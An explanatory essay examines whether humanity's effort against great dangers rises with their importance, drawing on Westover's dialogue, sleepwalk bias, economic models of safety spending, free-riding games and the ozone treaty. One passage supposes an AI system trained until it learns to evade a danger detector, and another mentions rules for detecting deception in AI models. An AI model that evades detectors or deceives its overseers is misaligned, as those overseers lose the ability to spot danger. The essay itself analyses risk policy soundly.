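# Whether humanity responds to great dangers in proportion to their size, and what that implies for estimates of AI doom

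## What the claim says and who has made it

Any forecast of a great danger, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), includes a guess about how hard people will work to prevent it. Many forecasters guess that humanity will devote more money, more people and better reasoning to a problem the more important and difficult it is. This is the proportional-response claim. Its holders treat humanity as a super-agent, a group described as if it were a single agent with beliefs, goals and plans.

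The claim directly affects p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss (definitions vary). Such an estimate is hard to make without some view of what governments, companies and researchers will do as the danger grows.

The plainest statement of the claim is in Alek Westover's *People will try to make ASI*, though Westover rejects it. The undated essay is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is smarter than humans, and much of it is a dialogue. A character called Bob expects humanity to "rise to the challenge" and to respond "with competence proportional to the magnitude of the issue". He expects the danger to become obvious and widely accepted years before it arrives, and thinks people will then stop building stronger systems. His reasons are that an AI would need frightening capabilities before it could take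 over, that nobody wants to die, and that small catastrophes would come before large ones. He is counting on the small ones to be warning shots, which show that a larger danger is real while there is still time to act.

Westover answers through a second character, Alice, who starts with how humanity has handled other dangers. Nuclear weapons have produced some twenty documented close calls, several of which might have ended in a launch if an operator had been in a different mood. Governments pay for research on dangerous viruses. Climate change gets a weak response despite a broad scientific consensus. Alice then argues that AI is a harder case than any of these, because it moves faster, experts disagree about the risk, the technology makes money until it goes wrong, and people find a bomb much easier to fear than a machine that outthinks them.

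Alice also does not expect agreement to arrive in time. AI companies have commercial reasons to believe their products are safe, and people get used to each new capability within months. Impressive performance will not alarm the people building AI, since it is what they are trying to achieve. If a clear danger sign did appear, she expects each country to treat it as a reason to build the technology first. Developers who had spent heavily on a system that set off a danger detector would be tempted to keep training it until the detector stopped going off, which might only mean that the system had learned to evade it.

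Alice's historical examples are weaker than her points about AI. She chose them herself, they are few, and the close calls can support either side of the argument, since none led to nuclear war. The incentives she describes don't depend on the historical analogies.

### Four claims in one

Bob's sentence contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Effort rises with importance. Importance here is the expected loss if nobody acts: the probability of the harm times its size. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same importance, on this measure, as the certain death of 80 million.
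2. Effort rises with difficulty, which is the amount of well-directed effort and time that a solution needs.
3. The quality of reasoning rises too. People facing a graver or harder problem look at better evidence, make fewer elementary mistakes and put the money where it helps.
4. The response is adequate, meaning large enough, good enough and early enough to prevent the harm.

A problem's importance doesn't determine how hard it is to solve, and even a threat to millions may have a cheap fix. A large effort isn't necessarily a good one either, since a frightened government can spend a fortune on the wrong thing.

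The difference between a proportional response and an adequate one matters most for AI. Suppose one problem is ten times as important as another and receives ten times the effort, but needs a hundred times the effort to solve. The response is proportional but fails, so a person can accept that humanity tries harder when more is at stake and still expect a disaster. A weak, badly aimed response is sometimes enough because the problem was easy, so even a person who thinks humanity is hopeless at setting priorities can expect to survive an easy problem.

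The word "proportional" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means that doubling a danger's importance doubles the effort spent on it. Few people who hold the view seem to mean anything so exact, so it is more charitable to test the weaker claim that effort increases with importance. That claim is much less reassuring, because even a slight increase in effort would satisfy it.

### Sleepwalk bias

The most careful argument on the optimistic side is about forecasters more than humanity. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed that forecasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster, and imagine humanity sleepwalking into it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the year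 2000 computer problem. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

Schubert gives two causes. The first is that extending a trend line is easier than working out how people will react to the trend and change it. The second is that speakers confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, all things considered, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take action. A warning sounds far too gloomy when listeners take it for a prediction.

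The difference is easy to put in terms of probability. A warning is a conditional estimate, a probability of disaster given a stated level of response. A prediction averages over all the responses that might occur, weighting each by its likelihood:

P(disaster) = Σ P(response) × P(disaster | response)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if people do little and a 5% chance if they act seriously, and that there is an 80% chance they act seriously. The warning is 50%, and the prediction is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. One person could quote the first figure and another the second without disagreeing about anything.

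Schubert suggests that a warning about what happens "if no action is taken" may move nobody, because everyone knows that some action will follow, whereas a flat prediction of disaster might. If such a prediction works, it makes itself false, which may be one reason people make it. Optimism can also make itself false, by persuading people to relax. Schubert says that even if the bias is real, it would be dangerous to let it weaken efforts against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization).

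He does not think sleepwalking never happens. After readers raised counterexamples he listed five conditions that make it more likely:

- the catastrophe comes too fast for people to react;
- it is unclear whether it will come, or the relevant people cannot easily observe it (he names the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability);
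- people can see it, but voters find other concerns more pressing, as with climate change;
- conflict gets in the way, as in the First World War, or free riding does, which is leaving others to pay for a benefit that one will share anyway;
- the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

The first three conditions concern noticing the danger in time, and the last two concern being able to act on it. Schubert guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations where these conditions hold and those where they don't. If so, they would expect too much sleepwalking on average and too little in the worst cases. Alice's description of AI fits several of the five conditions, so someone could accept everything Schubert wrote and still agree with her about AI.

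Schubert calls the bias a *pro tanto* consideration, one that counts in a certain direction but that others may outweigh. He also allows that people who study existential risk may have already corrected for it, or overcorrected. His examples are disasters that did not happen, which he picked because they illustrate the point. One reader replied that a proper test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble. Forecasters can also have sleepwalk bias even if humanity usually fails to act. If they expect people to act decisively against two predicted disasters in ten, and people act against four, the forecasters are too pessimistic, but people still fail to act decisively against most of the disasters.

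### The law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, went much further. His "law of slow-moving disasters", which a commenter quoted under Schubert's post, holds that whenever humanity sees such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". Adams's first example was Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun food, after which farmers improved their methods. His other three were that people expected a global nuclear war, but it has not come; that they expected oil to run out, but drillers kept finding more; and that they expected debt to ruin the American economy, but the deficit shrank. Schubert replied that his own claim was different, since Adams was stating what will happen all things considered.

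Other commenters criticized the list. One pointed out that a shrinking deficit still adds to the debt. Another thought Adams had misread Malthus, who described what would happen if population grew without limit. A third objected that the Cold War hardly counts as seeing a disaster and finding a way around it, since it ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, after several near misses. The comments also included the suspicion that some of the four were scares that sold newspapers, and never real disasters in the making.

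Several counterexamples followed. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War and did not. Hitler's generals went along with invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Traders before 2008 assumed that the authorities had tamed the business cycle. Schubert asked whether these were meant as cases of sleepwalking or of observers wrongly predicting that someone would act. The question is fair, because only the second kind counts against the bias he describes. Both kinds count against Adams's claim, at least where the disaster was slow and visible. The *Titanic* fits that description poorly because it sank within hours.

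Critics of the law have elsewhere added tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade, all of which were slow and in plain view. A defender replied that nobody can judge whether a response was prompt without first deciding what the disaster was, when to start counting and who was supposed to respond. That is true, but it hurts the law as much as it helps it, since a law that survives only because "avoid" has no fixed meaning doesn't rule anything out.

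A Wilson Center report on slow threats takes nearly the opposite view to Adams. Its contributors hold that slow problems "seldom galvanize people to action" even when they get attention, and they say this is because human brains evolved to notice other kinds of threat. If they are right, people have more time to respond to a slow threat but less motive, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

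### A pessimist in 2014 and an optimist in 2023

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the pessimistic case in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* in 2014. He had attended a meeting of prominent people from science, technology, finance and politics where someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices, such as making organ donation opt-out instead of opt-in. Everyone agreed that this was obviously good but would never become standard practice, and the meeting moved on. Muehlhauser argued that a civilization that cannot manage this should not be "playing with self-improving AGIs".

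A believer in the proportional-response claim can answer that hardly anyone ranks the rules for organ donation among the world's great dangers, so we should expect little effort to go into them. But a little effort ought to be enough for this reform, and by Muehlhauser's account people didn't make even that. The example is modest evidence about the quality of collective reasoning, but poor evidence about how effort grows with the stakes.

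The rest of his case is more general. He separates the difficulty of controlling AGI from the competence of the civilization that has to do it. He thinks controlling AGI requires philosophical advances that nobody has yet made, and that humanity may get only a few tries at something it would normally learn through dozens or hundreds of failures. He also expects a race, and draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation about hockey players. Without a rule requiring helmets, players don't wear them, because each gains a slight edge by leaving his off, yet nearly all of them would vote for such a rule. When they all go without helmets, nobody has an edge and they still get injured. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together.

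In a note, Muehlhauser asked whether humanity's competence keeps up with its capability, so that when a new power such as nuclear weapons appears, necessity makes people better at controlling it. Of the questions he asked, this comes closest to the proportional-response claim. Einstein thought that nuclear weapons had changed everything except "our modes of thought". Muehlhauser thought that humanity had handled them unwisely, though well enough to avoid a global catastrophe so far. He said that it would take at least a book to settle the question, and allowed that civilization might deal with AGI as it had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He counted fewer than five people in the world working full time on the technical problem as he understood it.

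Nine years later, in November 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many stories of AI catastrophe assume humanity will fail to notice the risk or do little about it, and that events had shown this assumption to be false. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a public statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett expected such responses to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve gradually and visibly over years, and people naturally care about not being killed. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

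Barnett's evidence is mainly about attention, as he recognized. He worried about hasty and badly designed regulation, and he granted that governments might act aggressively and still barely change the odds of extinction. Attention can also fade. In Westover's essay, Alice supports her side by citing the repeal of Biden's order and the failure of California's safety bill SB 1047 to become law.

The two men were describing different times, and their observations are more compatible than their conclusions. In 2014 few people believed that advanced AI was near, and almost nobody worked on its dangers. By 2023 the public was using AI systems and politicians were holding summits. Effort may well rise with the danger people can see, which doesn't always match the actual danger.

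### Humanity as an agent

The philosopher Toby Ord comes close to making that distinction. In a passage that Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes* reproduces from his book on existential risk, he imagines a threat heading toward Earth with a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction this century. He thinks there would be little debate about building a deflection system, and that the threat would "immediately become one of the world's top priorities". He concludes that people neglect existential risks mostly because they do not yet believe in them, and much less because they doubt that extinction would matter. He also recalls that the threat of nuclear war roused concern "from the elite to the grass roots", and that the conversation faded after the Cold War.

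On this view, people put effort into a problem according to how important they believe it is. But the asteroid is a thought experiment that favors the view, because the object is visible, everyone accepts the same number, and no company makes money from the impact. Ord (2020) also writes in *The precipice* that humanity currently lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" it needs to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

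Ord nevertheless writes about humanity as if it were a person. He compares it to an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its judgment, and in a 2019 talk he asked what "grand strategy for humanity" would give it the best chance of fulfilling its potential. He does this to explore what people could achieve if they acted together, not to describe how they behave. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) writes that humanity "is not a coherent agent"; people disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He notes that the same is true of companies and countries, yet people still speak of a company's interests. Anyone who infers that people will act together from what they could achieve by doing so has assumed the proportional-response claim without arguing for it.

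Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, takes seriously the possibility that humanity could literally be an agent. He describes an autonomous agent as one that controls its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. He calls humanity's present capacity for this "questionable" because no institution has enough control over what a world of separate states does, but he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs that global coordination sometimes works. He also observes that markets can produce good results that no participant was aiming at. This slightly supports the proportional-response claim, since humanity might respond in proportion without being an agent. For example, farmers who raise their yields for profit can help prevent the food shortages Malthus predicted without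 planning to.

### Five questions for every case

History can test the claim only if each case faces the same questions:

1. How large did people judge the danger to be at the time?
2. What money, people and time did they spend on it?
3. How good was their reasoning?
4. How difficult was the problem?
5. How much of the outcome was due to the response?

The first question is about what people judged at the time, because people can respond only to what they believe, and hindsight makes dangers look obvious if they led to disaster and exaggerated if they were averted. If that judgment was badly wrong, the error counts as a failure of reasoning under the third question. The second question is about amounts because "a great deal of concern" can describe a case in which almost no work was done. Difficulty has to be judged separately from the outcome, since otherwise any problem that was solved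 will look easy and any that wasn't will look hard.

The fifth question, which enthusiasts and critics of humanity both tend to skip, is why a disaster did not happen. The reason may be hard work, luck, or that the disaster was never likely. For example, decades without a nuclear war are what one would expect if governments had controlled their weapons well, but they could also have happened if governments had controlled them badly and been lucky.

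## What one rational agent would do, and why many states do less

Anyone who thinks humanity does too little about a danger needs some idea of how much would be right. Economists get one by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who controls all of a society's resources and wants only the good of its members. The planner keeps spending on a danger until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of risk reduction. Stopping earlier would leave out risk reduction worth more than it costs, and going further would take money from things people value more. Because the planner has no internal disagreements, it gives a natural standard for judging a divided world.

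The planner needs a price for risk, and governments already have one in the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,200 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $12 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life would then be $12 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate this value. Researchers ask people what they would pay, or they look at what people do pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

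In a country of 340 million people, a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) saves 34,000 lives in expectation. At $12 million a life, that is worth about $408 billion, so the planner would pay up to that amount. This figure leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born.

This method fails for large risks because the price comes from choices about small ones. Someone who would pay $1,200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not pay $1.2 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. Hardly anyone has $1.2 million, and losing each further dollar hurts more as a person gets poorer. For certain extinction, the same multiplication gives about $4,000 trillion, roughly 140 times what the United States produces in a year. A planner facing a large risk therefore needs a model that accounts for how much poorer the spending makes people.

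### What the planner would spend

The economist Charles Jones built one for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces the risk of extinction once. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious round numbers. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income on safety.

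The full model gives a much larger answer. The baseline case assumes that the person cares nothing about future generations and that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and devoting a whole year's GDP to safety would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time changes the best budget considerably.

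| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| The person also values one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

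These results show that even an ideal agent would not respond to a danger in strict proportion to its size. When the initial risk quadruples from 0.5% to 2%, the best budget rises less than threefold. As safety spending becomes less effective, the best budget first rises from 12.5% to 15.8% and then falls to 7.2%. If a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the best budget would be zero. A rational agent spends more on a harder problem only while the spending does enough good. Neglecting a grave danger can therefore be rational, but anyone who defends it this way has to show that the spending would have been nearly useless.

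The effectiveness of safety spending is also the number Jones had least evidence for. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the same unknown through a regulator who makes two promises about the most powerful AI systems: the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under roughly 1%, and no advance will arrive more than a year late. The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months even if the developer put all its computing power into safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, so even a perfectly rational regulator could make both promises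 without knowing whether it could keep them.

Shulman and Thornley ask the narrower question of whether the US government should buy a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, and still get $646 billion.

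The weak point of this calculation is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with what we know, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That claim seems modest, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but it is still a judgment. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the package would fail the test under their other cautious assumptions. Under their central assumptions, which use a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, it returns more than 20 times its cost, which leaves much more room for error. They estimate that actual spending against AI catastrophe is under $100 million a year.

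A third model, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), follows the planner over centuries. Technology makes people richer but also more dangerous to themselves. The planner chooses what fraction x of potential income to consume, giving up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. A positive α means new technology always raises the risk if x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β above α, so a society could lower the risk by putting everything it gains from new technology into safety.

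While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the risk rises. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Humanity reaches a safe future only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. Otherwise the risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth greatly increases the danger and research soon runs into diminishing returns.

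Their illustrative simulation starts in 1949 and has a present risk of about 0.1% a year. The planner spends nothing on safety until roughly the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. The best policy by the standard of people who discount the future at 2% a year therefore leaves about a 35% chance of eventual catastrophe, which is far from an adequate response.

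Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the long period of zero spending potentially unappealing, and say it results from their exact formula for risk, which they could adjust. They also find that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, since people would pass through the dangerous period faster. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) maintain that risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero. But this result is clearest for dangers that come from having a technology. For dangers that come from inventing it, which many people fear from AI, they found in 2024 that faster growth could raise or lower the risk.

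### Replacing the planner with many states

All these models assume one decision-maker. The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* objects that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits people everywhere whether or not they paid for it, so we should expect the world to spend less on it than a single planner would.

In a model with n equal states, each state chooses an effort x, and X is the total effort. This brings the world a benefit of B × X, which the states share equally, so each gets B × X / n. B stands for importance, since each unit of effort is worth more when there is more to lose. A state's effort costs it x²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before, and at effort x a small increase costs x per unit.

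A state that looks after itself compares that cost with its own share of the benefit, B/n, and stops when they are equal:

x = B/n for each state, so X = B

A planner counts the benefit to every state, which is B for each unit of effort, and so has each state continue until the next unit costs B:

x = B for each state, so X = nB

With ten states and B equal to 10, the states acting alone supply 1 unit of effort each, or 10 in total, and each has a net gain of 9.5. Under the planner they supply 10 each, or 100 in total, and each has a net gain of 50. Every state would prefer the planner's outcome, but each would gain even more if it cut its own effort while the others kept theirs at 10.

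If the problem becomes twice as important, the separate states' total effort rises from 10 to 20, and the planner's rises from 100 to 200. Free riding divides the effort by n, but effort stays proportional to importance. A historian who compared how these ten states dealt with several dangers would find that effort rose in proportion to the stakes, and might conclude that the states were behaving like one sensible agent, even though they were doing only a tenth of what such an agent would do. If each danger needed 15 units of effort, the states would solve the important ones and fail at the rest.

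Difficulty works the other way in this model. If each unit of effort becomes twice as costly, the states supply half as much.

The economist Scott Barrett (1999) draws a similar lesson from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's pursuit of self-interest leaves both worse off. He writes that a world without a central authority may be unable to sustain the efficient outcome, and that decentralization is "fatal to the collective good" when the players meet only once. But real states deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish free riding. The calculation above leaves this out, so a factor of n is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

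### Large states and thresholds

States differ in size, and having a large one can raise the total. Suppose five of the ten states merge. The new state receives half of the world's benefit and has five territories to work in, so it supplies 5 units in each, or 25. The remaining five states supply 1 each, which brings the total to 30 instead of 10. Every state gains from the merger, but the small states gain most because they benefit from 25 units that they did not supply. A larger stake alone would not raise the total. If one state received half the benefit but had only one territory to work in, like the others, it would do more, the others would do less by the same amount, and the total would still be 10.

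Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States has enough at stake to fund their proposed package alone, because it would come out ahead even if it paid the whole $400 billion and ignored every life saved abroad. If a different measure cut the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points but cost $1 trillion, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, and only a coalition that split the bill should fund it. Free riding between countries can explain why nobody funds the trillion-dollar measure, but not why the United States hasn't funded the cheaper package. For that, they point to the difficulty people have in grasping such risks and to free riding within the country. A person who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians have little to gain from addressing a danger that few voters know about.

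A threshold changes the problem more deeply. Suppose prevention is worth 10 to each of the ten states but works only if their total effort reaches 20. If each supplies 2 units, at a cost of 2, no state wants to drop out, because it would save 2 and lose 10. But if the others do nothing, a single state would have to supply all 20 units at a cost of 200, so it does nothing either. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of each other. The obstacle is now distrust, which a credible promise can remove. A large state can also remove it, as the merged state from the earlier example would, by supplying all 20 units alone at a cost of 40 for a benefit of 50.

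With a threshold, effort can rise with difficulty. If the states need 30 units instead of 20, and trust one another, they supply 30. They keep meeting the requirement up to about 45 units. Beyond that, the effort outweighs the benefit, and even a planner would give up. This assumes that the states know where the threshold is. Experimenters have tested what people do when they don't know.

### Four kinds of global public good

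Whether free riding ruins the response depends on how individual efforts combine. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods partly on this basis, and four of its types matter here.

- In a single best effort, one state or a small group can do the whole job. Deflecting an asteroid is an example.
- In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease, because the virus could spread again from the last place that had it.
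- In a total-effort problem, the contributions add up, as they do when countries cut greenhouse gas emissions.
- Mutual restraint means agreeing on what not to do, such as testing nuclear weapons.

The calculation with n states describes a total-effort problem, in which states have ample opportunity to free ride but the effort can succeed even if some do. A review of *Why Cooperate?* notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because their emissions are small. A single-best-effort problem looks much easier, because one worried and wealthy state can solve it. Toby Ord's imagined threat from space is a problem of this kind, so we can learn little from it about dangers that need everyone's cooperation. Even for single-best-effort problems, the reviewer expects too little effort without coordination, because each capable government would prefer that another one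 pay.

In a weakest-link problem, extra effort by the most worried countries does no good unless it helps the least able or least willing one. Rich countries can respond in proportion to the danger and still fail because of a civil war elsewhere. Mutual restraint has a similar weakness. Even if average concern is high, the outcome could depend on the state or company that thinks the danger smallest, since it is the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley argue that, other things equal, the AI developers who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to release a dangerous system.

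One danger can involve several types at once. Inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, while containing an outbreak at its source may depend on the weakest health system, so success at one doesn't predict success at the other.

### When a group counts as an agent

The problems so far arise because states want different things. But the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can fail to think like one agent even when its members have the same goals and each reasons perfectly. This is called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three voters must decide whether to sign a treaty against some danger, and all agree that they should sign if and only if the danger is serious and the treaty would work.

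| | Is the danger serious? | Would the treaty work? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority holds that the danger is serious, that the treaty would work, and that they should not sign, which contradicts the rule they all accept. Changing the voting threshold does not solve the general problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if a procedure accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts every member equally, and settles each question by the same rule, it will sometimes fail to produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

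A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these features. The three voters might vote only on whether the danger is serious and whether the treaty would work, and let those two results decide whether they sign. They would then sign a treaty that two of the three oppose. They might instead take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and reconsider. Either way, the group needs a procedure for keeping its views consistent, and its view on a question may differ from that of most members.

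List and Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on them together. A group that does this reliably enough is an agent, even though only its members think and move. A well-run company or court can qualify, and so can a state.

Humanity meets these conditions only in part. It has something like shared beliefs on a few subjects, where international panels of scientists agree on a summary for governments. It also has at least one nearly universal goal, which is to avoid extinction. But it has no procedure for turning many views into one decision that binds everybody, and no body required to find and fix contradictions, so governments can declare a danger grave at one meeting, endorse a remedy at another and refuse to pay for it at a third. Its only common means of acting are treaties that each cover one problem.

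The ten states in the calculation matched effort to importance without acting as a single agent, so this lack of agency is mainly an objection to the claim that higher stakes improve reasoning. In the treaty vote, higher stakes would make each voter think harder, but three careful voters could still produce a contradictory decision.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, finds three things that could let people, rather than competition, decide where the world is going: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a large advantage for defenders. A large defensive advantage would let communities refuse a harmful practice without fear of being conquered by rivals who adopted it, though it would not make humanity an agent. His main historical example of competition deciding the outcome is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers,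 but farmland fed larger populations, and the farmers tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread over nearly the whole world without anyone choosing that result.

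## The ozone layer and climate change

Ozone depletion and climate change are unusually similar problems. In both cases, people release gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and do damage far from their source. Rich countries caused most of the early pollution, no country could solve either problem alone, and scientists warned of both before most people had noticed any harm. Yet governments have almost ended emissions of the chemicals that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions are still at about their highest level ever.

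In the 2014 MIRI essay, Muehlhauser asked how anyone could study whether civilization is competent enough to handle AGI, and listed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's comparison of the two treaties as one starting point. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein attributes the treaties' different fates mainly to the costs and benefits each would have had for the United States.

### From spray cans to Montreal

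Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were first used as refrigerants, replacing fluids that were flammable or toxic, and later as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so each atom goes on to destroy more ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and in 1971 researchers had linked its loss to skin cancer. By one estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

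At the time, this was a theory about damage that nobody had observed. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative". Americans, who used nearly half the world's CFCs, acted anyway. Consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that could "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential products. American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. The sacrifice was small, since most people can manage without spray cans and nobody was yet asking them to give up their refrigerators.

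Most European governments thought the science too weak to justify the expense of restricting CFCs. Britain earned substantial foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. European countries adopted voluntary codes and overtook the United States as the main source of CFCs. American concern also faded. Little happened in the first two years after Ronald Reagan's election, and in 1982 members of the US delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the aerosol ban it already had, which would cost Americans almost nothing.

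In 1985, a paper reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by 40% between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the "hole" had grown to the size of the United States. It served as a warning shot, since it lay over a nearly empty continent but caught the public's imagination and changed the politics of the negotiations. In 1986 a detailed review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFC use would destroy a large part of the ozone layer.

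DuPont changed its position the same year and supported international limits. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable and had become bad for the company's reputation. Research on substitutes was going well, and American companies probably expected to sell them more successfully than their foreign rivals would. Officials in the Reagan administration remained divided until the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action.

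More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and the European Community had proposed a freeze. The countries agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 and to freeze the main halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992.

The negotiators also had to keep manufacturers from moving production to countries outside the treaty and selling CFCs to everyone else from there, a danger that DuPont itself pointed out. The treaty therefore included trade sanctions against countries that didn't join. As more countries join such a treaty, an outsider has fewer customers, so staying out becomes more expensive. This partly reverses the usual incentive to free ride.

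Poorer countries needed a different incentive. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years, then gave them ten more to halve it. A fund that started at $400 million helped them pay for the change.

In London in 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. This time the European Community pushed for a firm timetable, and Imperial Chemical Industries had recognized that it could make money from substitutes. By 2007, when Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the treaty, global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, and their concentration in the atmosphere had been declining since 1994. Scientists' estimates of when the ozone layer would return to its natural level ranged from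 2050 to 2068. On those estimates, even this quick and nearly complete response will take some 60 to 80 years to undo the damage.

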